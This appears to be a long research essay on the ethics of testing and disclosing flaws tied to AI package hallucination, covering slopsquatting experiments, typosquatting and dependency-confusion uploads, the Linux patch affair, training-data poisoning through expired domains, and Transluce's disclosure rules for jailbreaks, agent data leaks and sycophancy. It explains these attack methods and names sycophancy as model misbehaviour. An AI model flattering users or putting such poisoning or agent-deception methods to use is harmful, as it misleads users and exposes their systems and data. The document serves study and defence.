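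npm, which GitHub owns, is friendlier to security researchers. Since July 2026, npm has had a policy that permits "dual-use" software, such as tools for testing a network's defences, if the maintainers declare it and explain what it is for. That helps people whose packages do something that looks dangerous. It is no help with a package that does nothing. npm's terms prohibit malicious code even when someone submits it for research, and GitHub's *npm Registry* bounty rules make malicious packages ineligible, so a finder cannot upload one and claim a reward for it.

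One empty package would do little damage to a registry that already accepts uploads from anyone. The integrity argument is more persuasive when applied to many studies. If each new study of hallucination left a few test packages behind, defenders would find it harder to tell research from attacks. Churilov met a mild form of this problem. Other people had registered 25 of the hallucinated names within about six months, and the registries' records were mostly not enough to tell whether they were attackers, researchers or defenders.

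An empty package takes up almost no storage and mainly wastes the time of moderators and malware analysts. A PyPI moderator who opened the forum thread *PEP 541* said that many of the requests reaching the moderators concern squatting, and that there were many other cases, some with a long list of names under one account. OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records one package from "a campaign of probably pentest packages flooding PYPI". A pentest, or penetration test, is an authorized attack that checks someone's defences. These packages only sent the user's name and some details of the machine to the author, but analysts still had to examine them and log them as malicious.

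A single package that sent no information to anyone would cause far less work, but Spracklen and colleagues could not have learned much about 205,474 names from one package. A sample large enough to support a general conclusion would have started to resemble that flood, and PyPI also prohibits "automated excessive bulk activity".

How misleading an empty package is depends on its name. PyPI treats a "deceptively similar" project name as a form of impersonation. Among the invented Python names in the 2024 study, about 13% were within two characters of a real package's name, while nearly half differed by six or more. A package whose name doesn't resemble a real package's misleads people only because they will assume it does something. An honest description on the package's page would not help much, because a developer who runs the install command never sees the page. The objection is serious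 if the name contains a well-known company's name, as the one Lanyado picked did.

### Lanyado's empty package

Lanyado (2023), then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, warned in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* that attackers could register the packages that ChatGPT invents. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one non-existent package in answer to almost 30% of his 457 questions.

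After moving to another security company, Lasso Security, Lanyado repeated the work on a larger scale. For *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, he put 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages to four models. The hallucination rate ranged from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 to 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro. The rates for the GPT models were four to six times those that Spracklen and colleagues later measured. They do not explain the difference, but some of it probably arises because Lanyado seems to have counted questions that drew an invented package, whereas they counted individual packages, most of which were real.

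An attacker could not have used all of these names. The registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, reserves prefixes for large companies, and Go has no central registry. DeepLearning.AI's *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports that, among prompts that produced an invented name, only 21.2% of those for .NET and 2.9% of those for Go were exploitable. PyPI and npm offer less protection of this kind, which is one reason the research concentrates on them.

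Lanyado also wanted to know whether the attack would work "in the wild". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes a command-line tool that developers install as an optional part of a package with a different name. The models' installation instructions repeatedly used the tool's own name instead. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the Python package index, so Lanyado registered the name and uploaded an empty package.

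The number of downloads alone would have meant little, because security scanners and other automated systems fetch new packages whether or not anybody wants them. As a control, Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package under a meaningless name that nobody had any reason to request, so almost all of its downloads should have come from these systems. He could then compare the two packages to estimate how many downloads of the first came from elsewhere.

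Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic downloads" of the package in three months. He then searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. The Chinese technology company Alibaba gave instructions for installing it in the README, or introductory page, of its research project GraphTranslator. Hugging Face referred to it in one of its projects. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, Hugging Face removed the reference after Lanyado notified the company, and GraphTranslator's README no longer has the instructions.

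Someone working on GraphTranslator must have typed or pasted the wrong name into the instructions, but nobody has established where the name came from. It could have come from a model's answer, a forum post or a reasonable guess. Until Lanyado registered the name, the instruction on Alibaba's page would only have produced an error message. If an attacker had registered the name first, the instruction would have installed malware.

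### 15,000 or 30,000 downloads

Sources give two different figures for this experiment. Lanyado reports more than 30,000. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, which relies on reporting by The Register, gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also uses the lower figure.

The dates do not explain the gap between the two figures. Lanyado published on March 28 and already had three months of downloads, so the upload more likely took place in December than in January, the month Willison gives in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a short post about Lanyado's work. Both figures would then cover roughly the same period. Someone may have subtracted the automated downloads more strictly to arrive at 15,000, or the lower figure may be an earlier count. Lanyado published neither the raw total nor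 the number of downloads of the control package, so no one else can redo the calculation. The two statements are consistent, since more than 30,000 is also more than 15,000, and the lower figure is safer to quote.

Both figures are counts of downloads, not people. Companies often have servers that rebuild their software automatically and may fetch every package again each time, so a handful of projects with the wrong name in their configuration could produce thousands of downloads. The control accounts for machines that fetch everything, but a scanner that looks especially closely at packages with a famous company's name would have downloaded the first package and ignored the second.

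### What caused the downloads

Even with these doubts, the experiment produced evidence that counting hallucinations could not. Lanyado found that people or systems outside his control would fetch a package with a name that models invent, and do so thousands of times. He also found that PyPI would accept the name and leave an empty package in place for three months, despite its own rule. Spracklen and colleagues cite his work as having established that the attack is viable.

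He did not show that the models caused the downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that they could also have come from bad advice on bulletin boards or from users' own mistakes. The name is easy to guess. Hugging Face got the name wrong in its own project, which suggests that people make this mistake without a model's help, although a model could have written that code too.

The influence may also have run in the other direction, from people to the models. Churilov suggests that some names are common to all models because the models learned them from tutorials and forum posts that call a package by an informal name. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* describes a case that first looked like a hallucination but then pointed to "unintended data poisoning", meaning that wrong information had got into the training data by accident. If the Hugging Face name spread in this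 way, some of the downloads would have happened even if nobody had asked a chatbot for help.

To separate the two causes, Lanyado would have needed another control, a name that was just as easy to guess but that models do not suggest. This would have made the experiment more convincing but harder to justify, because it would have put a second misleading package on PyPI.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to other names. Lanyado chose this one because it was striking, and it referred to a popular tool that people were already trying to install. A name with no connection to real software would presumably attract fewer downloads, perhaps hardly any. An empty package also doesn't test the defences against malware, because it contains nothing for a scanner to find. Those defences have changed since 2024. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced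 that npm would check packages for malware as they are published.

### Whether an empty package harms anyone

The AI Incident Database originally called the experiment "an example of harm" and listed Alibaba among those harmed. This is hard to defend, because the package was empty and an instruction on a project's page doesn't prove that anyone at Alibaba followed it. Its later entry, *Organizations that incorporated fake dependencies*, uses the more cautious terms "purportedly" and "reportedly".

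The harm to people who installed the package was small. They lost the error message that would have told them the name was wrong, and found out only when the tool failed to run. But no attacker could use the name while Lanyado held it, and given how many requests were already arriving, that protection was probably worth more to users than the error message. It also matters that the package was empty, because the packages in the OSV record collected information from the machines they were installed on, and their creators may have considered that research too.

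A less obvious problem is that registering a hallucinated name can skew other researchers' results. Most of them detect hallucinations by checking names against the registry, and a registered name passes that check. If Lanyado uploaded his package in December 2023, it was probably on the list that Spracklen and colleagues took from PyPI the following January, and they would have scored every recommendation of it as correct. One name would not visibly change their rates, but they acknowledge the general problem and give it as one reason the rates are a lower bound.

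Registering a hallucinated name can also interfere with fixing the model. Churilov describes a 2026 method by Spracklen and others that trains a model to stop inventing packages, using the registry to determine which names are real. Its developers point out that if an attacker registers invented names in advance, the model would learn to treat them as valid. A harmless research package would have the same effect.

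### Who controls the name afterwards

Control of the package name is a bigger problem than the empty package itself. Whoever owns a package can publish a new version containing anything, and people who install the package afterwards will normally get that version. A researcher whose package has attracted thousands of downloads could therefore run code on other people's machines, and so could anyone who breaks into her account.

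The registry won't necessarily take the name back. PyPI says it will never reassign a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach. If she stops responding, it may treat the project as abandoned after at least a year without a release and six weeks of trying to contact her. Someone else could then ask for the name, though PyPI would want evidence that the old package was no longer in use.

Deleting the package may be worse, since on PyPI anyone can then claim the name unless the maintainers block it. npm blocks reuse of a deleted name for 24 hours. It introduced this rule after it removed some packages as spam and other people immediately published replacements under the same names (InfoQ, 2018). Those replacements were harmless. The delay prevents a quick substitution but doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait a day.

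Publishing the experiment adds to the risk, because attackers who read about it learn that this name gets thousands of downloads. Lanyado's package was still getting downloads when he published, and he announced no plan for the name. The best outcome would have been for PyPI to block the name permanently. PyPI already declares some names unavailable for security reasons, and npm puts placeholders where it has removed malware. A researcher could ask the registry for a permanent block before uploading anything, but the registry might prefer to block the name at once, which would protect users but prevent the experiment.

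At least some PyPI staff will answer questions about whether a hallucinated name can be registered. When Churilov sent them a list of such names in 2026, PyPI's security staff replied that their rules left 41 of them open to registration. Churilov didn't have to try registering any names to learn how many an attacker could register.

### Whether one demonstration is enough

Spracklen and colleagues could decline to register any hallucinated package names without weakening their paper much, because Lanyado had already done so. They were studying how often models invent names, and they could cite him for the claim that people install such packages. It isn't hypocritical to decline an experiment on ethical grounds while relying on his results, though there is some tension in doing so. A second upload would have broken the same rules as the first and added much less to what people knew.

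Lanyado had a better case for going ahead than anyone has had since. In late 2023, a security team with limited time could reasonably have doubted that the danger was more than theoretical and put the warning aside. He used one package for the test and one for the control, took no information from anybody's machine, and told Hugging Face about the mistake in its code. He should still have gone to PyPI first, since the squatting rule left little doubt that he needed permission, and he should have settled what would happen to the name.

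Some of his most persuasive evidence did not depend on the upload. He found the instructions at Alibaba by searching GitHub, which would have worked even if the name had still been unregistered. In that case, he could have reported that a large company was telling people to install a package that did not exist and that anyone could create. The download count was more newsworthy, but the search result was more useful to the companies because they could see from it which line to correct.

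Researchers can also learn about attackers without registering names themselves. The 25 registrations that Churilov found were about 1% of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed. These findings show that attackers have used names that models recommend, which an empty package could only imply, although they do not prove that the attackers got the names from a language model.

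The experiment may be worth repeating because the 2024 result is old, many developers now use assistants that install packages themselves, and nobody knows what share of the downloads came from models. Repeating Lanyado's design would update the download count but leave that share unknown. To justify another upload, a finder would need a design that can isolate the models' contribution, the registry's agreement in advance, and a decision about who will hold the name afterward. A registry that agreed to all this could run the test itself, so it would have little reason to let the finder hold the name.

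## Proving a flaw without acting on shared infrastructure

Before Lanyado, other researchers had tested suspected weaknesses on live services that strangers depend on. They used the package registries, the Linux kernel's review process and the web addresses behind large image datasets. The people who ran those services tolerated some of the tests but banned a whole university over one of them. In most of these cases, a safer method could have answered at least part of the researchers' question.

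### Misspelt and borrowed package names

*Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes how Nikolai Tschacher, for his bachelor's thesis, tested how many people would run a stranger's code because they got a package's name wrong. Over a few months, he uploaded about 200 packages with mistaken names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Each contained a program that ran during installation, sent information about the machine to his server and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package. His server received reports from more than 17,000 internet addresses. In 43% of cases the program had administrator rights, so an attacker could have taken over the computer.

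None of these users had agreed to take part. PyPI's operators knew about the experiment while it was running and mostly tolerated it, but they asked for changes. They wanted Tschacher's program to stop searching users' command histories for other package names they had got wrong. He used some of the names collected this way in a second round, and they worked well, so the most intrusive part of the experiment made it more effective, as it would have for an attacker. Edge considered the research legitimate but wondered what might have happened to Tschacher in the United States, where prosecutors have sometimes gone after researchers. In 2017, according to the news site LWN, PyPI began blocking new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, a kind of name Tschacher had used.

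Alex Birsan had much better consent for his 2021 experiment, at least from his targets. He said every company he targeted had given permission, through either a public bug bounty or a private agreement. Many companies keep internal packages on private registries. Birsan found that when a public registry offered a package with the same name, some companies' systems installed the public one. He uploaded packages under such names from his real account and labelled them as security research. The packages sent back enough information, such as a username, for him to tell whose machine had installed them. According to a BleepingComputer report reprinted by Privacy Ninja, he got into the internal systems of more than 35 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, and earned over $130,000.

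The companies could not give permission on behalf of the registries. Dustin Ingram, a director of the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, spent an hour taking down some of the packages. He objected to the burden on PyPI's volunteers and said there were better ways to protect everyone, including organisations that have no bug bounty. An hour is not much for a flaw that affected 35 large companies, but people at PyPI did that work while Birsan collected the rewards and the companies got the warnings.

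His imitators caused far more work. Sharma's *Grayhat pollutes npm, PyPI with thousands of fake supply chain dependencies* describes someone who uploaded more than 7,000 similar packages, with a note saying they were meant to draw attention to the risk. PyPI kept removing them, but the uploader kept adding more. Sonatype's *PyPI Flooded With 1,275 Dependency Confusion Packages* reports a later flood of packages that collected usernames and computer names. Sonatype thought these were probably demonstrations too, but they contained no note saying so.

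Birsan had warned people not to try this without authorization, so it would be unfair to blame him for the floods. Still, a registry that allows one such experiment should expect more, and PyPI has few people to deal with them. Its only full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 with a handful of volunteers and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

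### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send patches, or proposed code changes, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of the patches contained deliberate flaws, to test whether reviewers would notice them. The developers had not agreed to the test. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, and says that none got past review. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a count of five.

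The university's institutional review board (IRB), which checks research on people, could have stopped the project. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) write in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that the researchers and their IRB both missed the connection to research on human subjects. Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper could have rejected it. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the conference, later said that their scores had put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it, as Corbet (2021) reports in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*.

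The dispute broke out in April 2021, when the group sent more patches. The university says these were honest work, though of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, thought they were another experiment. He wrote that it "is wasting our time", LWN reports, and banned the university from contributing. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had to re-review 435 earlier contributions associated with the university. It found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Kroah-Hartman acknowledged that more than 80 developers helped with the reviews and fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*.

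All this work followed from a handful of patches that never entered the kernel. Technically, the experiment was completely reversible, since a reviewer only had to reject the patches, but the developers no longer knew whether they could trust the university's other work and could find out only by rereading it. The experiment also gave the researchers little evidence. Four or five patches are too few to establish how often reviewers miss a planted flaw, and the conference's reviewers remarked that people already knew an attacker could try this.

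Some people thought the outrage was excessive. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which employees click. Another replied that someone senior approves those exercises and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow them. A researcher who was among the first to complain to the conference argued that wasted time is also a harm and that publicly funded academics must meet a higher standard than businesses.

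The phishing comparison also suggests a better design. Reviewers could have volunteered months ahead to receive some flawed patches unannounced, while a trusted maintainer stopped those patches from going any further. The reviewers might have been slightly more alert than usual, but the test would still have surprised them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now let anyone study the public code and mailing lists, but require individual developers' explicit agreement for experiments on them. By taking part, developers consent to receiving patches sent in good faith, which excludes deliberately flawed ones. The Minnesota researchers withdrew their paper and admitted, in an open letter reprinted in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, that they should have found a way to consult the community and get permission first.

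### Expired web addresses

Many datasets for training image models are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They needed only the lists, domain lookups and the sellers' prices to calculate this.

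They could not tell from prices whether anybody still downloaded the older datasets, so they did act on live infrastructure. For each of ten datasets, they bought six expired domains and recorded the requests that arrived over twelve months. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error. Downloaders lost nothing, because an expired domain would not have returned an image anyway. They stored only a scrambled version of each visitor's internet address. On each domain's front page, they explained the study and offered to return the domain to any owner who had let it lapse by accident. Nobody got in touch. Their IRB classed the study as exempt from full review.

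Like Lanyado, they had to separate real users from automated traffic, and they had more to work with. The server received about 15 million requests a month. Carlini and colleagues counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it met three conditions:

- it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains
- it visited all six of the domains
- at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset

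For one dataset, these rules cut 2,401 addresses to 64. That still left more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers studied the harmful part entirely in private. To test whether so few bad images would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, this changed how the model classified a chosen image. They reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets adopted the integrity checks they recommended. One problem from Lanyado's experiment remains, because an attacker can buy the domains if nobody keeps paying for them and they lapse again.

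### Judging a live test

Consent only partly explains why people reacted so differently to these experiments. The people who downloaded datasets from Carlini's domains hadn't agreed to be counted, and neither had those who installed Tschacher's packages by mistyping a name. But the Minnesota researchers also hid who they were and took up the time of particular people who believed they were helping a genuine contributor. Tschacher and Birsan said openly what their packages were for, and Carlini's server required no effort from anyone. Four cases, each judged by a different community, are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that deceiving volunteers is much harder to excuse than observing strangers.

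The 2012 *Menlo Report* from the US Department of Homeland Security sets out principles for research on computer systems. In the same LWN discussion, David A. Wheeler lists four: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. The first three come from the older *Belmont Report* on biomedical and behavioural research. Kohno and colleagues explain that the *Menlo Report* applies them to everyone a study may affect, because work on a live system can reach people who never agreed to take part.

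Tschacher's experiment meets these principles unevenly. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, but his users got an explanation only after his code had run, and he read part of their command history without asking. He does better on beneficence, which means weighing harm against benefit, because most users lost very little and learned of a mistake that could have done them serious harm. Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. Programmers bore burdens and also benefited, but the registries' staff had some extra work too. On law and public interest, he was open with PyPI's operators, who tolerated the experiment but could not authorize him to run code on other people's computers.

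Kohno and colleagues explain why two reasonable people can still disagree after going through such a list. They wrote computer security versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In one scenario, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. No one can repair the flaw, and the scenario assumes no one will ever exploit it, but patients who hear about it may have the implant removed out of fear. A consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, would keep quiet. A deontologist, who judges it by duties and rights, would say that patients are entitled to know. Kohno and colleagues do not take sides. They want to help people, such as members of a conference committee, notice that they are reasoning from different starting points.

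Tschacher had more choices than uploading the packages or doing nothing. He himself suggested that registries search their logs for mistyped names, and PyPI could have counted many of the mistakes that way without running anything on anyone's machine. The logs would not have shown how many people install packages with administrator rights, but he could have asked a sample of programmers about that. If he had faced only the two choices, a consequentialist would probably have let him upload the packages, though perhaps not search through users' commands. A deontologist would have objected that he used 17,000 people for his own purposes without asking, and that it makes no difference that they came to little harm. Kohno and colleagues deliberately restricted their scenarios to two options and acknowledge that real decisions offer more.

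### What safer tests can establish

The easiest way to test for hallucinated names is to look them up. In the November check of the live registries, Churilov used two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and treated a name as absent only if all four results agreed. The two rounds took 14,821 requests, at no more than one per second to each server, and caused no errors. Churilov also used the creation dates of existing packages to tell whether a name had been free when the model invented it. Lookups can establish that a package does not exist, but not whether the registry would let a stranger register the name or whether anybody would install the package.

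Public download counts are also free to read, but they are hard to interpret. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas reports 233 downloads a week for a malicious npm package whose name resembles a hallucination. She offers several explanations, including AI recommendations, other packages that depend on it and outdated instructions.

A private mirror is a copy of a registry on the researcher's own machines. She can add a harmless package under an invented name, connect a coding assistant to the copy and see whether the assistant installs the package. Developers who agree to take part can use the same copy. These tests can show what a particular assistant or group of developers does, and whether a proposed safeguard stops it. They give little evidence of how often the same thing happens in ordinary work, and people who know someone is watching may be more careful than usual.

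A finder can use test accounts to prove some flaws in services that a provider hosts. If she suspects that an assistant reveals one customer's files to another, she can open two accounts and show that files from one appear in the other, without seeing anyone else's data. She still won't know how many real customers the flaw has affected, which only the provider can look up.

The registry's own log of failed requests is the best place to find out whether people try to install packages that don't exist. It records every attempt that reaches the registry, even if nobody has ever uploaded a package under that name. The registry could also compare names that models invent with equally guessable names that they don't, which Lanyado's experiment did not do. The logs are noisy because scanners and researchers produce failed requests too, and Churilov's lookups must have added some. They are also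 dangerous to share, because the missing names that people request most often are the ones an attacker would most like to register. The registry would therefore have to do the analysis itself and release only totals.

### Asking the registry which names are open

In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security staff and Socket, a security company, the list of names that all five models in the study had invented, and asked for an expert assessment instead of trying to register any. Churilov's paper reported 127 names, 109 Python and 18 JavaScript, but the stored data contained 121 Python names.

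PyPI's staff replied that 41 of the names could be registered, a little over a third of the Python names, whichever total is right. PyPI's list of prohibited names and its rules for treating variant spellings as one name excluded the others. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names could be registered. Of the other six, four began with a prefix that belongs to an organisation, one was an existing package, and one was a placeholder that npm had installed for security reasons.

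Together that makes 53 of the 127 names. The original check, which only looked for names missing from a list of packages, would have counted more than twice as many names as were open to attackers. A live lookup would have caught the existing package and the placeholder, but not the names that PyPI's rules block. Fiedler helped with PyPI's review, so this method also took up staff time. But he could choose when to help, or refuse, whereas Ingram had to remove packages that were already there.

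PyPI did not say which 41 names it meant. That was prudent, since an attacker would want a list of registrable names, and Churilov's list later leaked by accident. But it made the figure hard to update. When Churilov rechecked the data in November, 33 of the 121 Python names dropped out, including 26 correct imports that earlier versions had miscounted. Between 8 and 41 registrable names remain, depending on how many of those 33 were among PyPI's 41. Churilov has not tried to estimate the number and has asked PyPI for the list.

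All 12 npm names passed the November check, but the npm figure is still uncertain because Socket does not run npm and cannot speak for it. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders, and that its support portal sent them to a bug bounty programme unsuited to academic disclosure. Neither review could show whether developers would install packages under these names.

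### Registering names to keep attackers out

Some people register a package name that a model invented mainly to stop an attacker from doing so. Durnas, writing for the security company Aikido, describes a case from January 2026 in which a model had apparently merged the names of two real npm packages into one that did not exist. The name first appeared in 47 machine-written instruction files for coding agents, and it spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the files. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found the name unregistered and claimed it. The package then got a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to agents following the instructions, though so few downloads could also come from automated scanners.

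Eriksen had a stronger reason to register a name than Lanyado did. The instructions were already circulating, some agents install packages without asking, and correcting 237 repositories takes time. Churilov's experience suggests that getting npm to block the name might also have been slow. But the protection lasts only as long as Aikido keeps the name and secures its account, and a company that sells security products benefits from the publicity. Someone who claims a name in an emergency should tell the registry the same day and offer to hand the name over.

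Defensive registration works less well for names that have not spread. Nobody could have predicted which 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names other people would register, so a defender would have had to register them all to be sure of claiming those 25 first. Spracklen and colleagues found about ninety times as many invented names. Sharma recommends that companies publicly register the names of their own internal packages, which is more manageable because a company knows those names. For hallucinated names, it makes more sense for the registry to add them to its list of prohibited names, so that no outsider controls them.

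## Deciding whether the provider hears first, and for how long

A finder who can prove a flaw must decide whether to tell the provider before anyone else. Advance notice reduces harm if the provider can do something useful with the time; otherwise, the delay mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, August 2026) of Transluce, a non-profit that tests other organisations' AI systems, offers a rule for telling these situations apart.

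### How Transluce decides

Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws, and gives providers a much stronger claim to hear first about security vulnerabilities. A reproducible flaw belongs in that group if it meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would help them meaningfully.
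- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the provider about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is already on the market, Transluce generally discloses the flaw publicly within 60 days of telling the provider. It extends this limit only if both sides agree and the provider is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw, but it sets no maximum extension. The limit does not apply to unreleased models, which outsiders cannot yet attack. Transluce may also warn other providers whose models could have the same flaw, though its policy does not specify whether a provider warned later gets its own 60 days.

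Most of what Transluce learns about models' behaviour and safeguards falls into the other group, behavioural flaws. These have no deadline, and Transluce may publish them without warning the provider. It decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the provider is likely to fix it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, if a flaw is of little use to attackers, publishing it may let consumers choose a safer product.

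Because of the condition about a fix, a more dangerous flaw does not automatically mean more notice for the provider. That makes sense if the only purpose of an embargo is to allow time for a repair. But a finder often can't tell from outside whether a fix is feasible, and asking the provider already gives it notice. Providers can also do useful things short of a fix, such as warning customers or watching for attacks. Transluce's stated aim, to give notice where that is "reasonably likely to reduce harm", is broader than its test. A finder who borrows the test would do better to ask whether anyone could use the time to protect people.

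Transluce may withhold advance notice from a provider that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. A hostile provider given notice could suspend the finder's account or threaten to sue her before she publishes. The exception also gives providers a reason to offer legal protection. But if a serious flaw becomes public before it is fixed, the provider's users are exposed, even though they are not responsible for its conduct. On a strict reading, the exception could cover even Google, whose general bounty rules contain no promise not to sue. Transluce can still choose to give notice in such cases, however, and a finder who fears retaliation can ask a coordinator to pass on her report.

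### The AEF-1 standard and another evaluator's practice

Transluce designed its policy to satisfy requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during such evaluations. The standard dates from December 2025 and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce's summary of the requirement mentions no minimum notice or deadline, and evaluators who follow the standard handle notice in different ways.

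SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, shows developers its reports before publication, whatever the findings, so that they can identify confidential business information for it to redact. Developers cannot use this step to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio discloses whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Its stated reason for showing reports early is to protect confidential information, whereas Transluce gives notice mainly so that developers can fix flaws.

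SecureBio's published principles don't specify how many days' notice a developer should get. This matters less when SecureBio tests unreleased models, because the developer can still change the model before the public uses it. Someone who finds a flaw in a released model would need to set a deadline, because otherwise the developer could keep asking for more time while users remained exposed.

OpenAI's principles for outside safety assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is close to Transluce's practice for security vulnerabilities, but it is more than Transluce promises for behavioural flaws.

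Any rule that allows extensions works only if the evaluator is willing to refuse one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 does too little to protect evaluators' independence. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the provider or a direct competitor, so someone waiting for a job offer from the provider could truthfully answer no. He also argues that the standard cannot address an evaluator's hope of getting access to the next model. His examples concern undeclared ties and do not show that anyone delayed a report, but the same pressures would affect an evaluator when a provider asks for another month. Transluce acknowledges that, to get privileged access to a system, it may sign a non-disclosure agreement that prevents it from following its own policy.

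### A universal jailbreak

Transluce classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so researchers would normally tell the provider first. Such a jailbreak works consistently, people agree that it is undesirable, and it could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. It is less clear whether a specific fix exists. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper disagree, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

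If Google is right, a universal jailbreak arguably fails Transluce's test and counts as a security vulnerability only because Transluce lists it as one. Advance notice still makes sense, because even a provider that cannot remove the underlying weakness may be able to block the reported technique, and publishing the technique immediately would mainly help people who want the forbidden answers.

Most jailbreaks are not serious enough to count as security vulnerabilities. Transluce treats only a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards that way, namely those that apply broadly or concern a high-priority danger such as biological weapons. A jailbreak that only gets a model to swear would be a behavioural flaw. The provider's own labels are a poor guide to this distinction, because Anthropic takes reports of all jailbreaks as safety issues, through a different channel from security vulnerabilities.

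### A data leak through an agent

Suppose a company connects an AI agent to its files, and a finder discovers that an outsider can get the agent to reveal them. This breaches confidentiality, and security specialists have always treated such flaws as vulnerabilities. The finder has to show that the leak is reproducible, which may take many attempts, but nobody is likely to dispute that the behaviour is undesirable or that attackers could profit from it.

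The fix may be in the software around the model. Even if a provider can't make the model harder to deceive, it can withdraw a permission or require a person to approve any message that leaves the company. The finder should therefore describe the specific leak as the vulnerability. If she reports only that strangers can deceive agents too easily, the provider can reply that this is an open research problem.

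Under Transluce's policy, the provider hears first and has up to 60 days. That is far too long if someone is already stealing data, and the policy has no separate timetable for this case. In software disclosure, by contrast, Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, cut the deadline to seven days for a vulnerability that attackers were already using.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence, is one of Transluce's examples of a behavioural flaw. People who agree that it is bad may still disagree about whether a particular answer is sycophantic or merely polite. The harm usually requires no attacker, because the model gives the user bad advice while working normally.

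The provider probably won't have a specific fix. Users who know about the problem can protect themselves a little, for example by choosing another model or asking for criticism, and attackers learn almost nothing from publication. A finder can therefore reasonably publish without an embargo, though a week's notice would let the provider point out errors in her measurements.

A flaw that would not otherwise justify advance notice could do so if it appeared suddenly with a new version. The provider could then fix it by restoring the previous version, possibly within days.

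### Package hallucination

Package hallucination meets most of the criteria for a security vulnerability. It occurs at a reproducible rate, and many of the invented names recur. Nobody wants a coding assistant to recommend software that does not exist. Slopsquatters can exploit the mistake and cause harm as concrete as that from an ordinary software vulnerability.

The flaw does not meet the criterion for a fix, because neither retraining nor checking names against the registry solves the problem cleanly. Under Transluce's policy, it therefore counts as a behavioural flaw, in the same group as sycophancy, even though criminals can use it to infect computers.

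Transluce's factors for behavioural flaws do not settle the question either. The rate at which commercial models invent package names has changed little since 2024, so the provider is unlikely to fix the flaw during a normal embargo, which favours immediate publication. But whether secrecy protects the public depends on which part of the finding the researcher withholds. Developers can use a warning that models invent 4% or 5% of the packages they name, and attackers learn little from it. A list of invented names that are free to register would help attackers far more than developers.

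The policy also has no obvious place for the registry. Transluce notifies developers of AI systems and platforms that host them, and PyPI is neither. Yet PyPI can make an individual name safe by blocking it, a specific technical fix that the model's provider cannot apply.

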